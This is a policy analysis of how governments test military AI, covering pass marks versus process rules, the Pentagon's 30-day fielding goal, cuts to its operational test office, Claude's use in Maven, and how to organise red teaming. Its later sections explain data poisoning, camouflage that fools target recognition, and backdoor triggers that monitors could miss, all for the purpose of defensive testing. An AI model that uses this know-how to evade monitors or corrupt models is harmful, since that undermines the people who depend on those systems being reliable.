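Congress had not finished the next act by early December 2026. The House of Representatives passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin considering it fell short at 50 to 46. Staff from both armed services committees then negotiated a compromise, and at the start of December its text was expected within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the compromise does not become law before 3 January 2027, both bills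 expire and a new Congress has to start again.

Two of the Senate committee's provisions directly concern testing and control. Senator Mark Kelly added one to ensure that humans keep authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If Congress enacts it, part of a current internal policy would become law, and the Pentagon could no longer drop it simply by revising the directive. Courts and officials would still have to decide what human authority means when a weapon has a second to react.

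Section 917 of the Senate bill would authorise a new command for robots and autonomous systems and allow it to run operational tests. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the House bill has no such provision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a similar command on 30 September. Testers inside such a command would know the weapons well and could repeat trials quickly, but they would work for a commander whose job is to field those weapons. The Patriot evaluators came under pressure to support a software release even though they did not work for such a commander.

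*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, urged Congress in October to include robust safeguards in the final act. The compromise may do more about adversaries' AI than about testing. According to Eastland, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills that would restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Such limits may slow an opponent's AI, but they do not show whether American defences work against the systems that opponent already has.

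### Britain, NATO and India

Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that defence organisations must follow. It applies to AI across British defence, including office software, so it covers language models and planning agents that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it applies the rules.

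JSP 936 puts into practice the five ethical principles that Britain adopted in 2022. One requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to use the system. Project teams must consider ethical risks and produce evidence of quality, safety and security throughout a system's life. But there is no general maximum failure rate, so a senior officer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

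In October 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle calls for testing within "explicit, well-defined use cases" throughout a system's life, and the Pentagon's reliability principle has almost the same wording. In 2022 NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice, partly by writing a certification standard for companies and armed forces to use. The board aimed to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but no completed version appears to be public.

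NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for a shared landscape for testing AI, drawing on test centres in member countries. Common tests would save money and help allies trust each other's systems. If a Norwegian unit receives target data from a British model, for example, it needs to know what conditions the British tested the model in, particularly whether they tested it in snow. NATO's principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to carry them out.

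India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework for the armed forces in October 2024. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a system against five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These closely resemble the principles in Western frameworks, which suggests that governments broadly agree on what to test for. Few governments publish their results, so it is difficult to compare how rigorously they test.

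### The EU exemption and technical standards

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a soldier or a private contractor operates them. If a company also sells its vehicle-recognition model to the police, that civilian use can fall under the Act. For high-risk civilian systems, Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and resistance to attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. An army could choose to include the same requirements in its contracts.

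Aviation engineers have a longer tradition of testing safety-critical systems. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It sets out a process in which developers define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and trace each requirement through training to a test. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, so it excludes a command agent whose memory keeps growing.

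The standard is for civil aviation, but it could help a military buyer evaluate a model that detects runways or other aircraft. Deliberate attacks are mostly covered by separate aviation security standards. An aircraft developer therefore has to make sure that fixing a security weakness doesn't undermine the evidence for safety.

NIST, which publishes the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, unveiled its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. The evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The buyer still has to choose the pass mark for fielding a model, because a score of 90% may be enough for sorting invoices but far too low for identifying ambulances.

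### Which dangers the rules cover

| Instrument | Force | Reliability failures | Attacks on one's own AI | Adversary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal Pentagon policy | Yes | Yes | Only as part of the test conditions |
| NSPM-11 | Presidential order to agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes, through intelligence analysis |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fiscal 2026 act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Law | Indirectly | Yes | No |
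| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1532 | Law | No | Yes, by exclusion | No |
| Fiscal 2027 bills | Not law in early December 2026 | Senate proposal for a command that tests | Not the main aim | Limits on chip exports |
| JSP 936 | Internal British policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indian framework | Military guidelines | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAE and EUROCAE draft | Industry standard | Yes | Mostly in other standards | No |
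| NIST platform | Measurement service | Grades performance | Unclear | Not its stated purpose |
| EU AI Act | Law, with a military exemption | Civilian systems only | Civilian systems only | No |

Most of the general rules cover both reliability failures and attacks, often in the same sentence. This suits the officials who decide whether to field a system, because they need to know about both. But a programme could meet a single duty to test for both very unevenly, for example by running 3,000 ordinary trials and spending one afternoon on attacks.

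Rules for testing military AI mostly leave out adversary AI because a government can regulate only its own side. The White House has instructed the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, but these instructions set no test for American defences. A rule could require every counter-drone system to be tested against a surrogate that matches an enemy drone recovered within the past three months. The closest requirement in Directive 3000.09 is to test weapons against adaptive adversaries, which would cover an enemy's AI if testers included it in the scenario.

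### The case for pass marks

A pass mark set before testing makes a poor result harder for officials to set aside. Evaluators of the new Patriot software in 2006 reported that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were too frequent, but the officials who wanted the release could treat this as one consideration among many. If the Army had fixed a maximum number before the test, those officials would have had to change the number openly or delay the release. A pass mark also leaves developers free to choose their methods, and it could let a good system through quickly, whereas a process rule requires the same steps however well a system performs.

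Setting a pass mark involves more than choosing a failure rate. Suppose a buyer will accept a drone only if it attacks the wrong vehicle in less than 1% of engagements, and asks for 300 independent trials without an error. A drone with a true error rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time, so the buyer is well protected. But a drone with a true rate of 0.2%, five times better than required, passes only

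0.998^300 = 55%

of the time. The rule would reject nearly half of these good drones.

The buyer can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few errors. If a drone has a true error rate p and may make up to c errors in n independent trials, its chance of passing is

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. With 775 trials and up to three errors, a drone with a 1% error rate still passes only about 5% of the time, while one with a 0.2% rate passes about 93% of the time. The fairer test costs 475 more trials. "Sufficient confidence" in Directive 3000.09 leaves all these numbers open, so two programmes could apply it with very different chances of accepting a bad weapon.

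### The case for process rules

Some pass marks are too strict to verify by testing. In civil aviation, a failure that would destroy a large aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Aviation regulators can calculate failure rates for many mechanical parts, but for software they mainly require a disciplined process, with stricter checks where an error would do more harm. The draft standard for machine learning takes the same approach.

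Requiring a process also works better than setting a pass mark when nobody knows in advance what to measure. A pass mark for recognising vehicles in daylight would not have led anyone to look for snow, or for tracks in the sand that reveal a tank. Directive 3000.09 at least requires testers to analyse unanticipated behaviour.

Opponents create a similar problem, since they search for weaknesses that the pass mark doesn't cover. Civilian security evaluators partly address this under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. They consider how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take, and a product can pass by resisting attackers up to a stated level. An army could require that three specialists, given eight weeks and full access to a drone's model, find no pattern that hides more than one tank in five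 from it. The result would depend heavily on which specialists the army hired, so the rule would also need a standard for them.

Even a poor test can satisfy a process rule. An auditor can confirm that a red team attacked a drone, but needs much more expertise to judge whether the attacks were any good. Narrow duties are easier to check. Under a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, software teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified and record which models they used to write or test it, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. An auditor can see whether the record exists, although the record doesn't show that the code works.

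A rule can also prescribe the wrong process. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's general testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for the largest weapon programmes mostly lacked these practices. A programme could follow such a policy exactly and still discover a fault only when it was expensive to repair. The Pentagon planned to revise its department-wide test policy by the end of 2026, and the Army planned to revise its own by the end of 2027.

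Pass marks work best for known conditions that testers can repeat many times, while process rules work best for rare disasters, unknown conditions and opponents. Most military systems face all of these. Directive 3000.09 already has room for both approaches, because it sets testing duties and also calls for minimum thresholds to be developed. A single pass mark for every weapon would be a mistake, since an interceptor that fires at missiles over the sea can tolerate different errors from a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. A revised directive could require each programme to give the senior reviewers its own pass marks before the first trial, along with the number of trials and the skill of the red team that it will use to test against them.

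## Fielding new models within 30 days

Directive 3000.09 lists what testers must do before troops receive a weapon, but not how long they may take. The Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, sets a deadline for delivering new models (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth directs CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange deliveries with vendors so that troops can have the latest models within 30 days of public release.

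Hegseth asks for a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days, so CDAO could presumably hold back a model that did badly in tests. But keeping to the schedule becomes a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy has one other primary criterion, "model objectivity", meaning truthful answers without ideological tuning. It does not include reliability or resistance to attack among the primary criteria.

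The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth counts test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

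The board cannot waive the law that requires operational tests of major weapons before mass production. Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's testing manuals are internal policies, so the board's authority seems to cover them. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum reliability thresholds under the directive and also runs the board that can waive them. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

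### The case for speed

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which the department cannot rely on models that are "months or years old". In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026), meaning he would rather buy some systems that disappoint than leave troops waiting for better ones.

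Slow testing does leave troops with old models. If a vendor releases a better model every r months and testing takes d months, the newest approved model is on average

d + r/2 months old.

If a new model is released every four months, the model in use will be eight months old on average when testing takes six months, and three months old when testing takes one. CAISI put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking ability. An opponent who downloaded it on its release day could therefore have had a stronger hacking model than an American unit whose testing took six months.

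Whether a test is worth the delay depends on the harm at stake. Let b be the harm that the new model would prevent per day of use, and d now the length of the test in days. Let q be the chance that the test finds a serious fault, and H the harm that this fault would do in the field before anyone corrected it. The test is worth its delay if

q × H > b × d.

Suppose a model that warns of incoming attacks would save one life every 100 days. Delaying it for a 30-day test would then lose 0.3 lives on average. If the test has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would kill ten people, it saves 0.5 lives on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is 2%, the test saves only 0.2 lives and the model should be fielded immediately. For software that fills in travel forms, a fault would do so little harm that a few days of testing would probably be enough. The strategy contains no such estimates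 and applies the same 30 days to every use.

### What field use can teach

Hegseth wants to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days. Field use exposes models to conditions that testers didn't think to list. Any unit that tried Maven's early models in the Philippines would have quickly found that they performed badly against a green jungle background.

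Users discover faults faster when they use a system often and can recognise its errors. Suppose they notice and report one serious error in 20. At the rate assumed earlier for GenAI.mil, one serious error in 10,000 answers, the platform's 1,000 serious errors a week would lead to about 50 reports. A targeting tool with the same rates and 1,000 proposals a day would take about 200 days on average to generate its first report, by which time it would have made about 20 serious errors. Field use is therefore a poor way to find faults in targeting software, though it works well for office software, where errors are frequent and most do little harm.

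The strategy requires CDAO to track deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", and future funding depends mainly on the last two. These measurements would not necessarily show whether a tool is reliable. Usage can rise because a tool is good or because automation bias keeps people from checking it, and mission impact would capture errors only if CDAO defined it to include them.

### Anduril's drone boats

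In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel towed them to shore through the night, finishing at 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the failure, in a passage quoted by Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Navy told the Journal that it had handled the exercise safely. But in a routine follow-up report, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings unusual for such reports.

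Anduril replied that such difficulties are inherent in developing weapons, according to *Anduril Autonomous Weapons*, All Global News' summary of the Journal's article. Reuters documented failures of Anduril's drones in tests and combat. Company spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that Anduril pushes its systems "to the limit so that we can learn, iterate, and improve".

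This is a reasonable defence of a failed trial, because a fault that stops boats and wastes a night's work during an exercise could lose the boats and the mission off a hostile coast. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute similarly said in another Reuters report on failed drone-boat tests that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the systems can and can't do.

But the phrase "isolated examples" doesn't give a failure rate. Ten failures in 300 tests would be about 3%, which might be acceptable for a prototype but far too high for a weapon. Also, 30 boats can't be treated as 30 independent trials. If each had an independent 5% chance of stopping, the Navy would expect one or two to stop. When a whole group stops together, the likely cause is something the boats share, such as their software, and the average reliability of a single boat is a poor measure of that risk.

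The sailors' complaint about the company's representatives may matter more than the fault, because a team learns from a failed trial only if it knows what the software was supposed to do and what it did.

Failures also show up in combat, where they do more harm. Ukraine's security service found that Anduril's Altius drones often crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to the All Global News summary.

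### The critics' case

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but object that the Pentagon has not expanded its ability to evaluate models to match the pace at which it wants to adopt them. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a similar increase in evaluation staff or equipment. If each vendor released a new model every four months, testers would receive 24 models a year, or about one every 15 days. If they spent 30 days on each, they would always be testing two at once.

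A month is enough for some tests, since an evaluation harness like the planned Mystic Depot could put thousands of questions to a model in a day. Trials with people take much longer. If 20 officers each completed three realistic exercises a day for ten working days, they would complete 600. If no serious errors occurred, the rule of three would support a claim that such errors occur in less than 0.5% of exercises. If the exercises were split evenly among six kinds of mission, the bound for each kind would be about 3%. A commander who plans hundreds of strikes would probably want a lower figure.

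Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators come to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, as happened with Maven in Somalia. Kane and Chaudhry's evidence on error rates is weaker. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models invented facts in roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries. The benchmark dates from 2025, and its questions are meant to expose invented answers, so the results don't give an error rate for a model given the right documents.

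They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's seven main projects and has made no statement about their status. The second claim is overstated, since the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network in June.

The department has also struggled to deliver models quickly. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Adding a new vendor takes more work than updating an existing model, so these nine months are not a fair measure of the 30-day goal. Contracts and security approval may have caused more of the delay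 than testing did.

The Pentagon can save some of that time without dropping any tests. It is trying out AI agents that write part of the paperwork for security authorisations, according to Edwards. In its December 2025 review of the Pentagon's test policies, GAO also recommended using digital twins, virtual copies of a system that engineers can test alongside the real one. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. By 12 August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

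### Assurance in Memorandum 11

President Trump's Memorandum 11 of June 2026 extends the push for speed to all national security agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The assurance pillar requires them to carry out "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing.

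The two demands conflict only if somebody considers a test unnecessary, and the memorandum doesn't specify who decides this. Inside the Pentagon, the Barrier Removal Board can decide it for any test that the law doesn't require.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it. The published text partly supports them. It names no office that must test a model before staff use it, and the proposed AI test range depends on Congress providing funds. But it does give the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and standard test methods are due at the same time. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deployment deadline to the memorandum, but that deadline comes from the January strategy. Memorandum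 11 gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that new models arrive quickly.

It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which testers can measure with timed stopping trials like those proposed for the armed drone. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives. This is much harder to test, because a model can give the right answers in every trial for the wrong reasons.

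### Cuts to the operational test office

While the Pentagon was speeding up fielding, it shrank DOT&E, the office that independently oversees operational tests. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, including no more than one senior executive, and 15 military personnel, according to DefenseScoop. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. GAO reviewed the results in June 2026.

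Published figures for the office's earlier size range from 89 to 126, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts before the cut, filled or not | GAO's briefing slides |
| 106 | Civilian posts that were filled | GAO's briefing slides |
| 94 | People in the office: 82 civilians and 12 military | A defence official, May 2025 |
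| 89 | Authorised civilian posts in the areas GAO lists separately | GAO's appendix |
| 30 | Authorised civilian posts in June 2025 | GAO's slides and appendix |
| 45 | Authorised civilian posts in January 2026 | GAO's appendix |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the first two figures, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the third. The figure of 89 is the sum of the rows in GAO's appendix table. The 37 posts missing from that table may have belonged to units the office abolished, though GAO doesn't explain the gap. It is also unclear why the defence official counted 82 civilians when GAO found 106 filled posts. Authorised civilian posts are the best basis for comparison. They fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76%, and then recovered to 45, which is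 64% below the original number.

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO's appendix shows that 173 is the number after about 90 programmes were dropped, not before, as Breaking Defense reports. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, reports a fall from 251 to 152, which may reflect counts on different dates. Not every removal was a loss of oversight, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office decided that the rest no longer needed its attention.

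Even with a shorter list, each authorised post covers more programmes, up from 2.1 before the cut to 5.8 after it, and still 3.8 with 45 posts. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They also pointed to a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, one of the techniques SABER's red team can use against AI. The office lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and had less room for secure work on classified programmes.

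Staffing has recovered unevenly. By January 2026 the cyber assessment programme had regained nine of its original ten posts, while land warfare had regained five of 19. The cuts would therefore probably weaken a test of a self-driving vehicle more than a test of a network's defences.

Oversight of rapid programmes was also weak. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which lets the armed forces field new equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

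GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but it didn't identify a weapon for which this had happened. Its review covers weapons in general, so it doesn't measure the effect on AI, and a chatbot for office work may never have been on the testing office's list. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the cost of faulty weapons will far exceed the savings, but nobody has published figures that would settle this.

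On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, leaving outsiders with less material for their own checks. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is plausible, since a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails is useful to anyone planning to fight it. But the restriction was weak, because POGO found the reports still accessible on the same website on 17 August, with only the links removed. POGO has since published copies and argues that the removal appears to violate federal laws requiring public, unclassified reports.

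### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. These numbers measure pace, but they don't show how many proposed targets were correct or how many the staff rejected.

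The public test results for Maven compare the software with soldiers at recognising objects in images, so they are little help in judging a language model that ranks targets. To test such a model, evaluators would need to compare its rankings with priorities that experienced officers had agreed on in past cases. They would also plant out-of-date or false intelligence about a target to see whether the model still ranked it near the top. No results of such tests have been published, but Central Command or its contractors may have run them in secret.

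The pace alone doesn't prove that people failed to check the targets. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which 63 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. Twenty analysts would have less than ten minutes per target in the same shift. An evaluation before the campaign should have measured the staff's error rate at the pace the campaign would require, because a rate measured on a quiet day would be too low.

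Civilian deaths in a campaign that used AI are not in themselves evidence that the software caused them. An investigation would have to establish what the model proposed for the particular strike, which intelligence it used, what the analyst saw and who approved the attack.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic will make earlier test results less useful. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered personnel to remove its products. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August, but Michael said that Claude would still be gone by the end of September, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi*. Any evidence on how Maven performed with Claude may not apply to Maven with another model. Testers could give both models the same past cases and examine every target on which the models disagree, but they would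 need continued access to Claude. Memorandum 11 allows agency heads to make exceptions of up to a year for testing when they end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. A similar exception for Claude, which staff used in Iran, would let testers compare it with its replacement.

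## Whether reliability and adversary testing should be separate

The Pentagon has few testers to spare for AI, given its smaller operational test office and the 30-day deadline for new models. It could run reliability testing and adversarial testing as separate programmes, each with its own managers, staff and budget, or combine them into one.

### The case for two programmes

The two kinds of test need different statistics. If a system completes n random trials without failing, testers can be about 95% confident that its accidental failure rate is below 3/n. That bound doesn't cover attacks, because an opponent doesn't choose inputs at random. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) reports simulations of a power grid in which AI agents manage congestion. Hostile software that learned by trial and error which disturbances did harm exposed significant weaknesses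 compared with random disturbances. However, the researchers used the same overall method for natural and hostile disturbances, so their result supports searching separately for the two kinds of failure more than it supports having separate organisations do the testing.

Secrecy is a stronger reason for separation. Every operator should know that a drone does badly in snow, but few people should know which paint pattern hides a tank from it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their study for the US Air Force, notes that an opponent's AI may be vulnerable to similar attacks, so research on such attacks needs suitable classification. It also suggests considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions kept unused until a war so that opponents can't study them.

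Reliability and adversary tests also need repeating on different schedules. Reliability results go out of date when the software or its conditions of use change, but adversary test results can go out of date even if neither changes, because somebody invents a new attack. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, therefore urges the government in *AI Red Teaming* (2024) to keep red-teaming its AI systems throughout their lives.

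A single team may also neglect work that does less to improve its published results. Suppose a team has 100 days and can run 30 independent reliability trials a day. If it spends half its time on attacks and sees no accidental failures, it can claim a failure rate below 0.2%. If it drops the attacks and still sees no failures, it can claim a rate below 0.1%. A manager under pressure could easily drop the attacks to get the lower figure, even though the drone would be no better. A separate red team with its own budget would prevent this.

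### The case for one programme

When a drone starts missing tanks, its operators may not know at first whether the cause is fog or enemy interference. The National Academies committee defines "AI corruption" to include both deliberate and unintentional interference, because either can lower precision and recall. Ordinary tests can also catch some attacks, such as poisoning that makes a model worse overall.

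*AI Red Teaming*, a blog post from the US cyber-defence agency CISA, treats AI red-teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of software testing. CISA argues that software testers have worked on both safety and security for more than four decades, and that AI specialists should build on their experience. But it also defines red-teaming as third-party evaluation, so its position is compatible with an independent red team inside a common testing programme.

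The skills needed for reliability and adversary testing overlap more than the case for separation implies. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US network of university researchers in systems engineering, calls for testers to search for conditions that disprove their safety assumptions. Reliability testers already search for the conditions in which target-recognition software performs worst, much as an attacker would search for a paint pattern to fool it.

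Reducing the risk of ordinary failures can increase the risk of attack, and vice versa. Retraining a drone on pictures from the front helps it cope with snow but gives the enemy a chance to influence those pictures. The National Academies committee calls this an inherent trade-off. Keeping the training data on a separate network makes tampering harder but slows updates. A battle reserve model is hard for an enemy to study, but it gets no field use that could reveal ordinary faults. Majumdar and colleagues advise organisations to check that repairs made after red-teaming don't introduce new problems, which is difficult if another organisation holds the tests that would reveal them.

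### Whether robustness costs accuracy

A model can be accurate because it relies on clues that an enemy can change. Suppose a drone can recognise tanks by colour, which works on 97% of ordinary tanks, or by shape, which works on 92%. Developers who want the highest accuracy will choose colour. If the enemy then repaints a share a of the tanks and the drone misses all of those, its overall miss rate is

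0.03 × (1 − a) + a.

The version that relies on shape misses 8% of tanks whatever their paint. The two versions miss equally often when about 5% of tanks are repainted, so the colour version is better below that share and the shape version above it. A commander who receives "97%" from one office and "vulnerable to paint" from another can't make this comparison. He needs each version's miss rates for repainted and unrepainted tanks, and an estimate of the share repainted. The enemy chooses that share, and has more reason to repaint tanks if the drone relies on colour.

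In this example, robustness lowers accuracy by five percentage points, but the loss would disappear if a sharper camera made shape as reliable as colour. Real models combine many clues, so developers have to measure the loss for each model.

Early research generally found that making a system more robust to attack reduced its performance. In 2023 the National Academies committee wrote that performance "often goes down" as robustness improves, and that researchers did not understand this trade-off even on benchmark images. The committee also considered those benchmarks inadequate for simulating attacks in military operations, and recommended that the Air Force fund research to measure the trade-off under operational conditions.

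The committee quoted one contrary result. Certified patch defences, which guarantee that no pattern within a limited area of an image can change the model's answer, had previously reduced accuracy and slowed the model down. Salman and colleagues reported in 2022 that vision transformers, a type of image model, gave better guarantees without a substantial drop in ordinary accuracy.

One kind of certified defence works by voting. The model sees the image many times, each time with everything blank except one vertical band, and each band votes for a label. If a hostile patch is m pixels wide and each band is b pixels wide, the patch can touch at most m + b − 1 bands. Each of those votes could move from the leading label to the runner-up, which changes the margin by two. The leading label is therefore safe if its margin is greater than

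2 × (m + b − 1).

If a 224-pixel-wide image is divided into overlapping 19-pixel bands, one starting at each pixel column, the winning class must lead by more than 100 votes to guarantee that a 32-pixel patch can't change the answer. If 170 bands vote "tank" and 54 vote "truck", the lead is 116 and the guarantee holds. At 150 to 74, the answer may be right but has no guarantee. Each band shows less than a tenth of the image, so a model that handles missing parts badly loses accuracy, though vision transformers handle them better. The guarantee doesn't cover a pattern wider than 32 pixels, such as paint over a whole hull seen up close.

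Vassilev and colleagues still reported the trade-off in NIST's 2025 taxonomy. Better models can apparently reduce it, at least for some attacks, but testers can't assume it has disappeared.

Safeguards on language models may also make them less reliable. The National Academies committee cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after the company added guardrails. But OpenAI compared the base model with the model after all its further training, so the guardrails may not be the only cause.

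### How the National Academies divide the work

The committee gives the work to three groups but wants them to cooperate closely.

| Group | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Testers | Measure losses of performance from any cause, try the attacks that red teams have found, and check the monitors that should notice a failure |
| Cyber defenders | Keep opponents away from models and training data, and limit their ability to send queries |
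| Red teams | Look for new ways to attack at every stage, from development to retraining |

No single group can protect a model against backdoors alone. Testers can't try every possible trigger, since even a black-and-white mark of 8 by 8 pixels has 2^64 possible designs, and trying a million a second would take about 585,000 years. Cyber defenders therefore have to protect the training data, while testers make a model fail through a simulated backdoor and check that a monitor detects the change. The committee recommends such monitors for attacks that degrade overall performance, but they could easily miss a backdoor that hides six marked tanks among thousands of vehicles, because it would barely change the average.

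The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) recommends that red teams be "integral to AI T&E, although independent", rather than a separate enterprise. It puts them under the senior official who would lead AI testing for the Air Force. At the time, nobody below the service chiefs and the Secretary of the Air Force had enough authority to make the necessary changes across the department.

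Reliability and adversary testing can have the same leader without following the same timetable. The committee heard of a case in which late flight tests delayed the testing of an AI component on the same aircraft, and it warned against letting the wider weapon programme hold AI tests "hostage". Adversary testing could be delayed in the same way if a red team had to wait for every reliability trial to finish.

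### FAIREST and the minefield

The Pentagon's developmental testing office has sponsored a more unified scheme, SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), or FAIREST. It helps testers plan how to evaluate AI-enabled systems' responses to disturbances, which it calls "catalysts", and puts hostile and accidental ones in the same taxonomy. FAIREST's nine elements span three phases: planning for resilience, responding to a disturbance, and working with human operators.

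Under SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a system, or the people running it, should detect a loss of performance, find its cause, respond, evaluate the response and retest. Operators should be ready to step in and have justified confidence in the system. Most of these requirements make sense for both fog and sabotage, although the right response may depend on which one caused the loss.

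The researchers demonstrated the method by simulating several agents crossing a minefield in reduced visibility. Agents using a FAIREST strategy encountered fewer mines than those using the degraded model. The published summaries don't give the number of mines, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The comparison shows only that the strategy was better than carrying on with a degraded model.

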